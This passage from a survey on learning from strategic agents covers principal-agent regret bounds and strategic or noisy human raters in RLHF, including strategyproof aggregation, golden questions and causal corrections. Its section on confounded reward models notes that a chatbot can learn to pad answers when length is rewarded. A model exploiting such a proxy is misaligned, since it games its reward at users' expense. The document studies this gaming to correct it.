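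Compared with a seller who knows the value and faces a myopic buyer, this seller loses a total on the order of log T + (1/(1 − γ)) log(1/(1 − γ)) over T rounds. The second term comes from the buyer's patience and doesn't grow with T. If the buyer's value changes at random from round to round, the loss is on the order of √T + 1/(1 − γ), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Delay removes the agent's incentive to mislead, but later actions can still depend on a persistent type. A student's first-term score carries as much information about their schooling after ten terms as after one. Haghtalab and colleagues don't need an instrument because their principal sees the agent's action and knows its own payoff function.

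### Learning from type reports

In *Learning to Lead*, Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025) study a principal who knows much less. They repeat Myerson's model, in which agents report a type, for T rounds with the same agent. At the start of each round, the agent gets a new private type, drawn at random and independently of earlier rounds. The round then runs as follows.

1. The principal announces a menu, which has one lottery over the principal's own actions for each type the agent could report.
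2. The agent reports a type, truthfully or not.
3. The principal draws its action from the lottery for that report.
4. The agent takes a hidden action, both sides see the outcome, and each receives a reward.

For example, the principal might be a company with three possible offers, and the agent a customer whose needs change from month to month. The agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards and knows everything about the game, including the principal's algorithm. The principal doesn't know either side's reward function, how common each type is, the discount factor or the number of rounds, and it sees only its own rewards.

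The principal first has to make the agent nearly myopic. Suppose nothing the agent does in a round can affect the menus of the next ℓ rounds. Wu and colleagues prove that the agent will then give up at most

2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ)

in the current round by misreporting, where B is the largest possible reward. With B = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.10 for a delay of 50 rounds and 0.0005 for a delay of 100. During the delay, the principal either repeats the same menu or offers a dummy one on which every report leads to the same lottery.

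Since the principal doesn't know γ, it sets the delay to about (log n)², where n is the number of times it plans to update its menu. This eventually exceeds the delay that any fixed γ requires, but n may have to be very large. With n = 10,000, the delay is 100 rounds. If γ is 0.99, the formula gives a limit of 73, which is useless when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

### How sector tests find the agent's preferences

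A nearly myopic agent reports whichever type comes with the lottery they like best. The principal can therefore treat each report as a choice from a menu of lotteries, whether or not the report is true.

The principal needs only the agent's relative preferences over its actions to predict these choices, because adding a constant to all of a type's rewards, or doubling them, does not change what it chooses. So with three actions, each type's preferences reduce to a direction in a plane, given by an angle between 0° and 360°. A lottery that departs slightly from equal probabilities also has a direction. If all the lotteries on a menu depart from equal probabilities by the same distance, the agent's expected reward from each is a constant plus a positive multiple of the cosine of the angle between the agent's direction and the lottery's. The agent therefore chooses the lottery whose direction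 is closest to its own.

A sector test offers lotteries in three directions, ω − δ, ω and ω + δ. Only a type within δ/2 of ω will choose the middle one. The principal repeats the menu until every type has almost certainly occurred, then checks whether the agent ever chose the middle lottery.

Suppose there are three types, at 40°, 100° and 250°. The principal first tests each half of the circle and finds types in both. It then tests the four quarters, finds one type in each of the first three and none between 270° and 360°, and discards the last quarter. Ten more halvings narrow the interval containing each type to less than 0.1°.

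With more than three actions, each type has several angles. The principal estimates them one at a time and has to work out which angles belong to the same type, because it never observes the type. When it looks for the next angle of one type, it therefore adds to the menu lotteries that suit the types it has already located, so that those types choose them instead of the middle lottery.

Wu and colleagues prove that the number of rounds this takes grows only as a power of log n, while the error shrinks like n^−50. Even so, for n = 10,000, their algorithm sets aside a million rounds for this stage, about half of the total.

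### Optimistic about rewards, pessimistic about incentives

The principal's expected reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities on the menu. The weight on an action's probability in a type's lottery is the type's frequency multiplied by the principal's reward from that action with that type. The principal estimates these weights by regressing its rewards on the menus it has announced. It then chooses the menu with the highest expected reward consistent with the data, much as OPME does.

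It treats the agent's incentives in the opposite way, accepting a menu only if every type strictly prefers its own lottery under all agent preferences that are still plausible.

The employer and worker in the first section show why the two need different treatment. If the employer pays 3 for the best result, the worker makes a large effort and the employer earns 3.5. Paying 3.01 lowers the employer's earnings to 3.49. But if the employer pays 2.99, the worker switches to moderate effort and the employer earns only about 2.5. A guess that is even slightly too optimistic about what the worker will accept can therefore be expensive.

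### The regret bound and its assumptions

Wu and colleagues compare the learning principal with one who knows everything about the game and faces a myopic agent. Regret over T rounds is T·u∗ minus the learning principal's expected rewards, where u∗ is the reward per round from the informed principal's best menu. They chose this benchmark because the best result achievable against a strategic agent is usually too hard to calculate. Restricting the benchmark to menus that make truthful reporting optimal doesn't lower u∗, by the revelation principle.

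For large enough T, the expected regret is at most

C × √T × (log T)³

where C depends on the problem but not on T. The average loss per round therefore goes to zero, at nearly the best possible rate. In practice the guarantee may be very weak, because C grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Even if C were 1, the bound would be larger than T until T reached about 25 million. Wu and colleagues report no experiments.

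The theorem requires finitely many types and actions, bounded rewards, and a positive probability for each type. Each type must have a single best hidden action for every action of the principal, and there must be some menu that gives no type a reason to misreport, even after small changes to the menu. No two types may have the same relative preferences over the principal's actions, or exactly opposite ones.

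Admissions could easily violate the condition on preferences. If drilled and undrilled applicants both only want a place, they will choose the same lottery from any menu, so no sector test can distinguish them. The theorem applies much better to customers with different tastes.

### Agents who choose with some error

People don't always pick their best option. Chen, Wang and Yang (2023), in *Actions Speak What You Want*, assume that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(η × value), where η measures how rational the agent is. Economists call this a quantal response. If one of two options has a value 1 higher than the other, an agent with η = 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and an agent with η = 5 does so 99.3% of the time.

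This noise makes learning easier in one respect, because how often the agent chooses each option shows how strongly they prefer it, while a perfectly rational agent's choice shows only which option they prefer. With η = 1, a principal who sees the agent choose one of two options 73% of the time can infer that the agent values it by 1 more than the other. The agent's behaviour also changes gradually with the principal's policy, unlike that of the worker who switched when the pay fell by 0.01.

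Chen and colleagues estimate the agent's rewards from its actions by maximum likelihood. They then plan optimistically during live interaction and pessimistically with recorded data, and they prove that the average loss goes to zero in the live case. Their agent may plan ahead over a whole episode, but it always responds to the policy the principal has announced for that episode. Unlike the shop's customer, it never tries to influence the principal's choice of policy for the next episode.

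### When the agent is too patient for delay to work

Delay works only if agents discount the future. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, consider an agent who doesn't, and whose type stays the same for all T rounds. A budget limits the agent's total squared deviation from myopic behaviour. They prove that the best learning rule has worst-case regret on the order of log T or the budget, whichever is larger, capped at order T. If the budget lets the agent deviate by a fixed amount in every round, the principal's average loss never goes to zero.

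Their proof relies on imitation. Suppose an agent would benefit if the principal mistook it for a slightly different type. If the principal could reliably tell the two types apart, the agent could gain by copying the other type's behaviour. Both types would then produce identical data, so no learning rule can be accurate for both as long as the budget is large enough to allow the copying.

Earlier work described the same problem without the budget. In *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023), the principal cannot stop an agent from acting as if it had different rewards. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024) adds that the principal can then at best learn the pretended rewards. An agent can pretend without much calculation. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026), the agent picks one false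 profile and imitates it in every round.

Güçlü and colleagues' result builds on a game that Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026) analysed in *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games*. In that game, a principal who explores first and then commits to an incentive has regret on the order of √T against a myopic agent, but a patient agent may prefer to make the regret grow in proportion to T.

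It also matters whether the principal knows how patient the agent is. In *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (2026), one player repeatedly divides a dessert and the other chooses a part. If the divider's strategy works well against choosers who tolerate only small losses, a chooser who secretly tolerates larger ones can imitate a myopic chooser with different tastes. The divider's losses then grow in proportion to T. Wu and colleagues' principal doesn't know the agent's patience either, but a growing delay eventually exceeds it because γ stays fixed as T grows, whereas the chooser's tolerance grows with T.

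Manipulation can occasionally help the principal. In an example from Güçlü and colleagues, the principal's poor learning rule estimates the agent's type at 46% of its true value on average, while the agent wants the estimate to be three times the true value. With a small budget, the agent raises the estimate to 48%, and the principal's average loss falls from 0.1461 to 0.1457. A larger budget raises the loss to 0.1546. The gain is tiny and comes from offsetting part of the rule's bias, so a principal with an unbiased rule would not benefit in this way.

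A persistent type can also help the principal, who can learn it once and then use it. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani and Bernasconi, 2026) studies payments to agents whose hidden type is their cost of effort. The best achievable regret over T rounds is on the order of √T if the type is fixed and T^(2/3) if an adversary chooses a new type each round. For a million rounds, these are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

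### Confounded rewards and transfer

Of the models in the next table, only the strategic MDP and its online version cover both confounded rewards and a change of population.

| Work | Does the agent try to influence later policies? | Hidden type | Does the principal see the agent's action? | Confounded rewards | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Hu and colleagues | No | New at each step | Not in general | Yes | Yes |
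| Haghtalab and colleagues | Yes | Fixed or new each round | Yes | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No | None | Yes | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | New each round | No | Avoids the bias | No |
| Güçlü and colleagues | Yes | Fixed | With noise | No | No |

Wu and colleagues model a hidden type that affects the principal's reward. They avoid the resulting bias by regressing the reward on the menu, which the principal chooses without information about the current type. The regression shows which menus work for the current population, but the estimated weights depend on how common each type is, so they don't apply to a population with a different mix of types.

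Truthful reports could solve this problem, although Wu and colleagues don't pursue the idea. If every type prefers its own lottery, the principal can use the reports to sort its records by type. It could then calculate its average reward for each type and action, and reweight these averages to match the target's mix of types. It can't do this in the strategic MDP.

*Dynamic service fee pricing under strategic behavior* by Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2024) may come closest to combining patient agents with an instrument. Güçlü and colleagues cite it as a study of forward-looking buyers, and its subtitle refers to "actions as instruments".

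The instrument can remain valid with patient agents if a new type is still drawn at random at every step and the noise still depends only on the type and on chance. The average noise is then zero for each state and action, however the agents choose their effort, so the moment equation still holds. Patient agents therefore can't bias the estimate of R∗, but they can weaken the instrument by responding less. A principal who wants to transfer the policy also has to know how patient agents in the target population would respond, and a feedback model that assumes myopic behaviour would mispredict those responses.

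## Raters and users whose feedback trains AI systems

Much of the feedback that shapes AI systems comes from people with a stake in the result. A paid rater may want to finish quickly, or may want a chatbot to share their political views. A listener may skip a song they enjoy so that a music app won't play many more like it. The strategic MDP describes parts of this well, but its principal always sees a reward in the end, whereas a company that trains a chatbot on people's opinions often doesn't.

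### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The company then fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that the scores explain the choices. In the usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

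exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the quantal response from the previous section with η = 1. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time, A's score must be about 1 higher than B's and 2 higher than C's. The model then predicts that raters will choose B over C 73% of the time. The company fits the scores by maximum likelihood and trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

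### Where the strategic model fits and where it breaks

| In the strategic MDP | Paid rater | User of a music app |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's action | Answers shown, payment, rule for using the ratings | Songs played, rule for using the clicks |
| Private type | Tastes, opinions, expertise | Tastes |
| Hidden action | How carefully to read, whether to answer honestly | Whether to react as they would if nobody were recording it |
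| Feedback | Reported comparison | Likes, skips, listening time |
| Reward | Usually unobserved | Sometimes visible, as when a user renews a subscription |

The last row is the biggest problem. The ratio in the admissions example divided a change in college results by a change in test scores. In RLHF, the company has no separate measure of reward to use as the numerator, because it infers the reward from the raters' reports. Suppose one rater truly values a cautious answer 1 point above a bold one, and another is indifferent but answers as if the gap were 1. Both choose the cautious answer 73% of the time, so no amount of this data can distinguish them.

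The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains that most of a chatbot's later training can rely on some notion of a correct answer, such as the solution to a maths problem or a program that passes its tests. Companies use preferences when there is no right answer, for example to decide which of two poems is better. They therefore have no outcome to observe in the cases where they depend on ratings.

Even if the principal observed the outcome, the theory would not always fit. A customer's purchase causes a shop's profit, but a student passes an exam because of an AI tutor's explanation, not because of the rating the student gave it. The principal's action therefore has a large direct effect on the reward, and the instrument can't separate that effect from the effect of the feedback unless the principal knows the form of the direct effect. A tutoring company that saw exam results would do better to learn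 from them directly and ignore the ratings.

### Listeners who steer a music player

The clearest evidence that people adapt their behaviour to a learning system comes from *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), in which Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. After exclusions for technical problems, failed attention checks and extreme values, 657 remained. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose every song at random, so differences in recommendations could not explain differences in behaviour.

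The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another third that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest nothing new.

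Participants who were told about likes and dislikes used these buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who were told about listening time. Expecting personal recommendations led participants to make 3.6 more likes and dislikes, 3.0 more skips within a song's first five seconds and 6.9 more other clicks on the player, and to spend roughly 18% less time per song on average. Participants over 35 adapted about as much as younger ones. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants reported using similar tactics on real platforms, such as browsing in private mode or ignoring content they liked.

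Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the instructions never mentioned the other clicks, which rose anyway, and that people who were told only about listening time used the like button less. It is harder to explain why the description of the algorithm did not have a significantly larger effect on people who expected recommendations. The effect should have been larger for them if they were adapting only to get better songs later. Cen and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that participants already had beliefs about algorithms from other platforms.

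In strategic MDP terms, the experiment shows that the principal's announced rule shifts the feedback, satisfying the relevance condition. It doesn't show that the feedback became less truthful. A listener who presses "like" more often to get better recommendations may be giving the company more accurate information. Listeners and the company also want much the same thing, whereas labelers who disagree about how a chatbot should behave have a reason to mislead.

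### What one strategic labeler can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study strategic labelers. Each of k labelers has a reward function that is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with weights reflecting how much the labeler cares about each. A labeler may answer comparisons as if their weights were different. The company wants the policy that maximizes social welfare, defined as the average utility across labelers.

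A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can expect to gain by basing their answers on false weights, whatever the other labelers report. A weaker version, ε-strategyproofness, allows an expected gain of at most ε. The definition applies to the weights behind the answers rather than to single answers, because otherwise a labeler who corrected a mistake afterward would count as a manipulator.

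A small example in the paper shows how a labeler can gain by misreporting their preferences under standard methods. Suppose one labeler cares only about accuracy and another only about warmth. Answer a scores 1/2 on both, while answer b scores 3/4 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. With honest reports, a has a total value of 1 and b only 0.75, so the company picks a. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, a's reported total falls to 0.5, below b's 0.75, and the company picks b. The first labeler's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to 0. Labelers can also manipulate a method that maximises the utility of the worst-off labeler instead of the total.

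The damage can far exceed the manipulator's gain. Suppose ten labelers each get 0.1 from answer a and nothing from b, while an eleventh gets 0.01 from b and nothing from a. The eleventh can tip the choice to b by claiming a strong preference for some feature of b that nobody cares about. Total utility then falls from 1 to 0.01.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that one labeler can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad. This is true relative to what the company could have achieved. However, their proof adds up the labelers' utilities, while their definition of welfare averages them. If M is the largest utility, positive or negative, that their model allows a labeler to report, one labeler's false report can change the comparison between two policies by at most 2M. The other labelers therefore can't lose more than 2M in total, which averages at most 0.2% of M per labeler when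 there are 1,000 labelers. A lone manipulator matters most when there are few labelers, or when the others care only slightly about the choice. This limit on the loss doesn't apply to a large group with the same slant.

### The price of making honesty pay

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. They prove this by treating the labelers as voters and applying the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, when there are three or more possible winners, the only voting rule that nobody can manipulate is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always decides.

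Suppose the dictator among ten labelers values answer a at 1 and answer b at almost 1, while the other nine value b at 1 and a at 0. The method must pick a, for an average of 0.1, although b would give almost 1. Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help in general. Suppose each of k labelers has a different favourite that is worthless to everyone else, and they all share a second choice that they value almost as highly. The lottery always picks somebody's favourite, so it achieves only about 1/k.

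This limit applies to methods without payments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes several methods that use payments. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, participants pay for the loss that their reports cause to others. The labeler who feigned a dislike of warmth would gain 1/4 but owe 1/2, and so would do better by reporting honestly. Peer-prediction schemes instead reward people according to how their answers relate to other people's, so the right answer need not be known. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and look for conditions under which a company can do without them.

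### The median rule

Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate).

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from that labeler's comparisons.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers. Doing this for every combination of weights in the confidence sets gives a set of possible medians.
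4. Choose the policy with the best worst-case value over that set, much as PLAN does.

Suppose three labelers give humour the weights 3, 1 and −2. The average is 0.67 and the median is 1, so either way the chatbot should be funny. If the third labeler reports −10, the average drops to −2 and the chatbot turns serious, but the median stays at 1. The labeler could change the median only by reporting a weight above 1, which wouldn't make the chatbot any less funny.

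The rule avoids the 1/k limit because of an assumption that the chatbot can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Each feature is then a separate choice between two options, and a majority vote between two options is safe from manipulation. But real answers involve trade-offs, such as between brevity and detail, so it is doubtful that the guarantee carries over to language models.

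With exact knowledge of the reported weights, the method is fully strategyproof. With n comparisons per labeler and d features, a labeler can gain at most a constant times

κ × √(d/n)

ignoring logarithms. The factor κ is large if the labeler's comparisons say little about some policy that the company could end up choosing. PLAN needs good data only on the best policy, but here a false report could lead to almost any policy, so the data have to cover them all. Halving the possible gain takes four times as many comparisons.

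If the labelers are honest, the loss in welfare is at most on the order of

√(d/k) + c × k × √(d/n)

where c measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using the median in place of the average, and the second from estimation error. Halving both terms takes four times as many labelers and 64 times as many comparisons from each, or 256 times as many in total. The bound also holds when labelers follow any strategy that is best for them whatever the others do.

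The first term depends on the claim that the median approaches the average as the number of labelers grows. The proof in the March 2025 version assumes only that the labelers' weights are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, which isn't enough. If two thirds of labelers give humour a weight of 1 and the rest give it −5, the median stays at 1 and the average at −1, however many labelers there are. A chatbot that follows the median will be funny, even though the minority loses more in total than the majority gains. The convergence result therefore also requires the median and the average to be equal, as they are when opinions are spread symmetrically. The main text of that version reports no experiments.

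### Paying raters to take care

Many paid raters will never use the chatbot they help train, so they have little reason to steer it. But they do have a reason to save effort, which creates moral hazard. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a company that can compare a sample of a rater's answers with experts' answers, or check whether the rater's answers are consistent with each other, and write a contract that depends on the result.

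Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, mix questions with known answers into raters' work and pay a bonus to raters who do well on them. Suppose careful raters get 90% of these questions right and careless ones get 50%. If the bonus requires at least 15 correct answers out of 20, careful raters earn it 99% of the time and careless ones 2%. If careful work costs a rater $5 more than careless work, the rater will be careful when the bonus exceeds about $5.20.

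According to Liu and colleagues, the golden questions should have highly certain answers and look like the ordinary questions. In their experiments, such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the attention checks common in surveys. Golden questions give the company an observed outcome for a small part of its data, but only where the right answer is undisputed, so a careful rater who slants the answers to contested questions would still earn the bonus.

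### Honest disagreement and honest mistakes

Raters can contradict each other because their preferences differ, even if none of them is strategic or careless. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies raters whose preferences depend on a hidden type, and argues for asking raters to compare three answers instead of two. Suppose half the raters like short answers best, then medium, then long, and the other half have the opposite order. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, just as it would if all raters chose at random. If raters pick the best of three instead, nobody in these two groups picks the medium answer, whereas a third of raters would pick it if they chose at random.

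Raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities can also change the preferences they report. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studies this effect with theory and experiments. For instance, a rater may prefer that a robot take the long way round because they think it would fall on the stairs. If the robot is good at stairs, the report misleads the company even though the rater was sincere and attentive. The remedy here is to bring raters' beliefs closer to what the agent can do.

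Feedback also contains plain errors. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) found substantial noise in a widely used set of comparisons published by Anthropic, and removing the labels that its method flagged as wrong improved the results of several training methods. However, a method that removes unusual labels could also remove honest minority opinions. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) proposes identifying genuine preferences by whether they stay the same when the question is asked in an equivalent form. Answers that reflect no real opinion, or one that the rater made up on the spot, tend to change.

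Checking for consistency won't identify a strategic rater, who may tell the same lie every time. A company could instead copy the design of the music experiment and randomly vary whether it tells raters that their answers will affect the system. A rater with a genuine minority taste should answer the same way in either case, while one who is trying to steer the system has less reason to exaggerate when told the answers won't affect it, provided they believe this.

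### Confounding in reward models

A reward model can learn the wrong criteria even from honest, careful raters. If better answers in the data also tend to be longer, the model may reward length itself, and the chatbot will learn to pad its answers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) represents this with a causal diagram in which a spurious factor such as length directly affects the rater's label. The ideal correction would compare each answer with one that differs only in length, but it is very hard to cut a 100-word answer to 50 words without changing anything else. The paper instead trains the reward model so that its scores are statistically independent of the spurious factor. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the model's internal representation of an answer into a part that should affect the reward and a part that shouldn't, and trains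 the second part to carry no information about the reward.

Both methods require someone to decide what is spurious. If longer explanations really help beginners, a reward model whose scores are independent of length will undervalue them.

Corrections can also fail to remove the bias they target. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines a published method that subtracts the part of each score that length predicts. Across all the answers in a standard test set, the method cut the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But for a company that generates several answers to a question and keeps the best one, what matters is the correlation among answers to the same question. That correlation became stronger in three of four leading reward models, with shorter answers scoring higher. On a set of school maths problems it became stronger in all four, with longer answers scoring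 higher.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes instrumental variables as the remedy and states that they recover the true effect of an answer's quality on human preference. An instrument for quality would have to improve answers without changing their length, format or tone, and it is hard to think of one. The effect of length is easier to study, because a company could randomly instruct its chatbot to write longer answers and see whether they win more comparisons. If the longer answers don't win more, length was only correlated with quality in the old data. If they do, either raters favour length for its own sake or the extra words contained something useful, and the comparisons alone can't show which.

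Comparisons remove one kind of confounding. A strict rater is equally strict about both answers, so the strictness cancels out. Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM*, aim to learn reward models more cheaply from clicks, copies and upvotes, where it doesn't cancel out. An expert may ask harder questions and also upvote less, so a naive reward model would underrate answers to hard questions. People also choose when to react, and a missing upvote may mean only that the user was busy.

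Another option is to ask raters for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) uses their reasons to tie each preference to the feature the rater had in mind. Under changed conditions, its reward model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives, and policies trained with it did up to twice as well on new tasks. However, a strategic rater can give false reasons too.

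### Honest reports or corrected ones

Incentive design and the causal correction of Yu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues ask the principal to know very different things.

| | Incentive design (median rule) | Causal correction (strategic MDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Separately observed outcome | Not needed | Needed for every recorded interaction |
| What agents want | Must be known in form: each wants the final policy to suit their own weights | Needed only to predict how a new population will respond |
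| Data | Comparisons sorted by labeler, covering every policy that might result | Varied actions by the principal, unrelated to the agents' types |
| Main structural assumption | The policy can set each feature independently | The principal knows how its action enters the reward |
| Old records | Useful only if labelers already had reason to be honest | Useful if past actions varied enough |
| What it estimates | The labelers' preferences, including any honest mistakes | The effect of the feedback on the outcome |

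A shop that sees its profits can correct for customers' strategic behavior afterwards, but a company that wants to know which poems people prefer has no such outcome to check their answers against, so it has to get honest answers in the first place. If the company already knows the right answers to some questions, called golden questions, it could estimate how far each rater's reports depart from the truth and adjust that rater's other reports. This assumes that raters err in the same way on contested questions as on settled ones, which is least likely for raters with an agenda.

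Giving labelers an incentive to report truthfully also does not solve the problem of transfer. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the labelers are representative of the people the system should serve. If most labelers are young professionals and most users are not, even a perfectly strategyproof method will learn the wrong group's preferences. Because the company knows which labeler gave each report, it could reweight the labelers to match its users, but only on characteristics it can observe.
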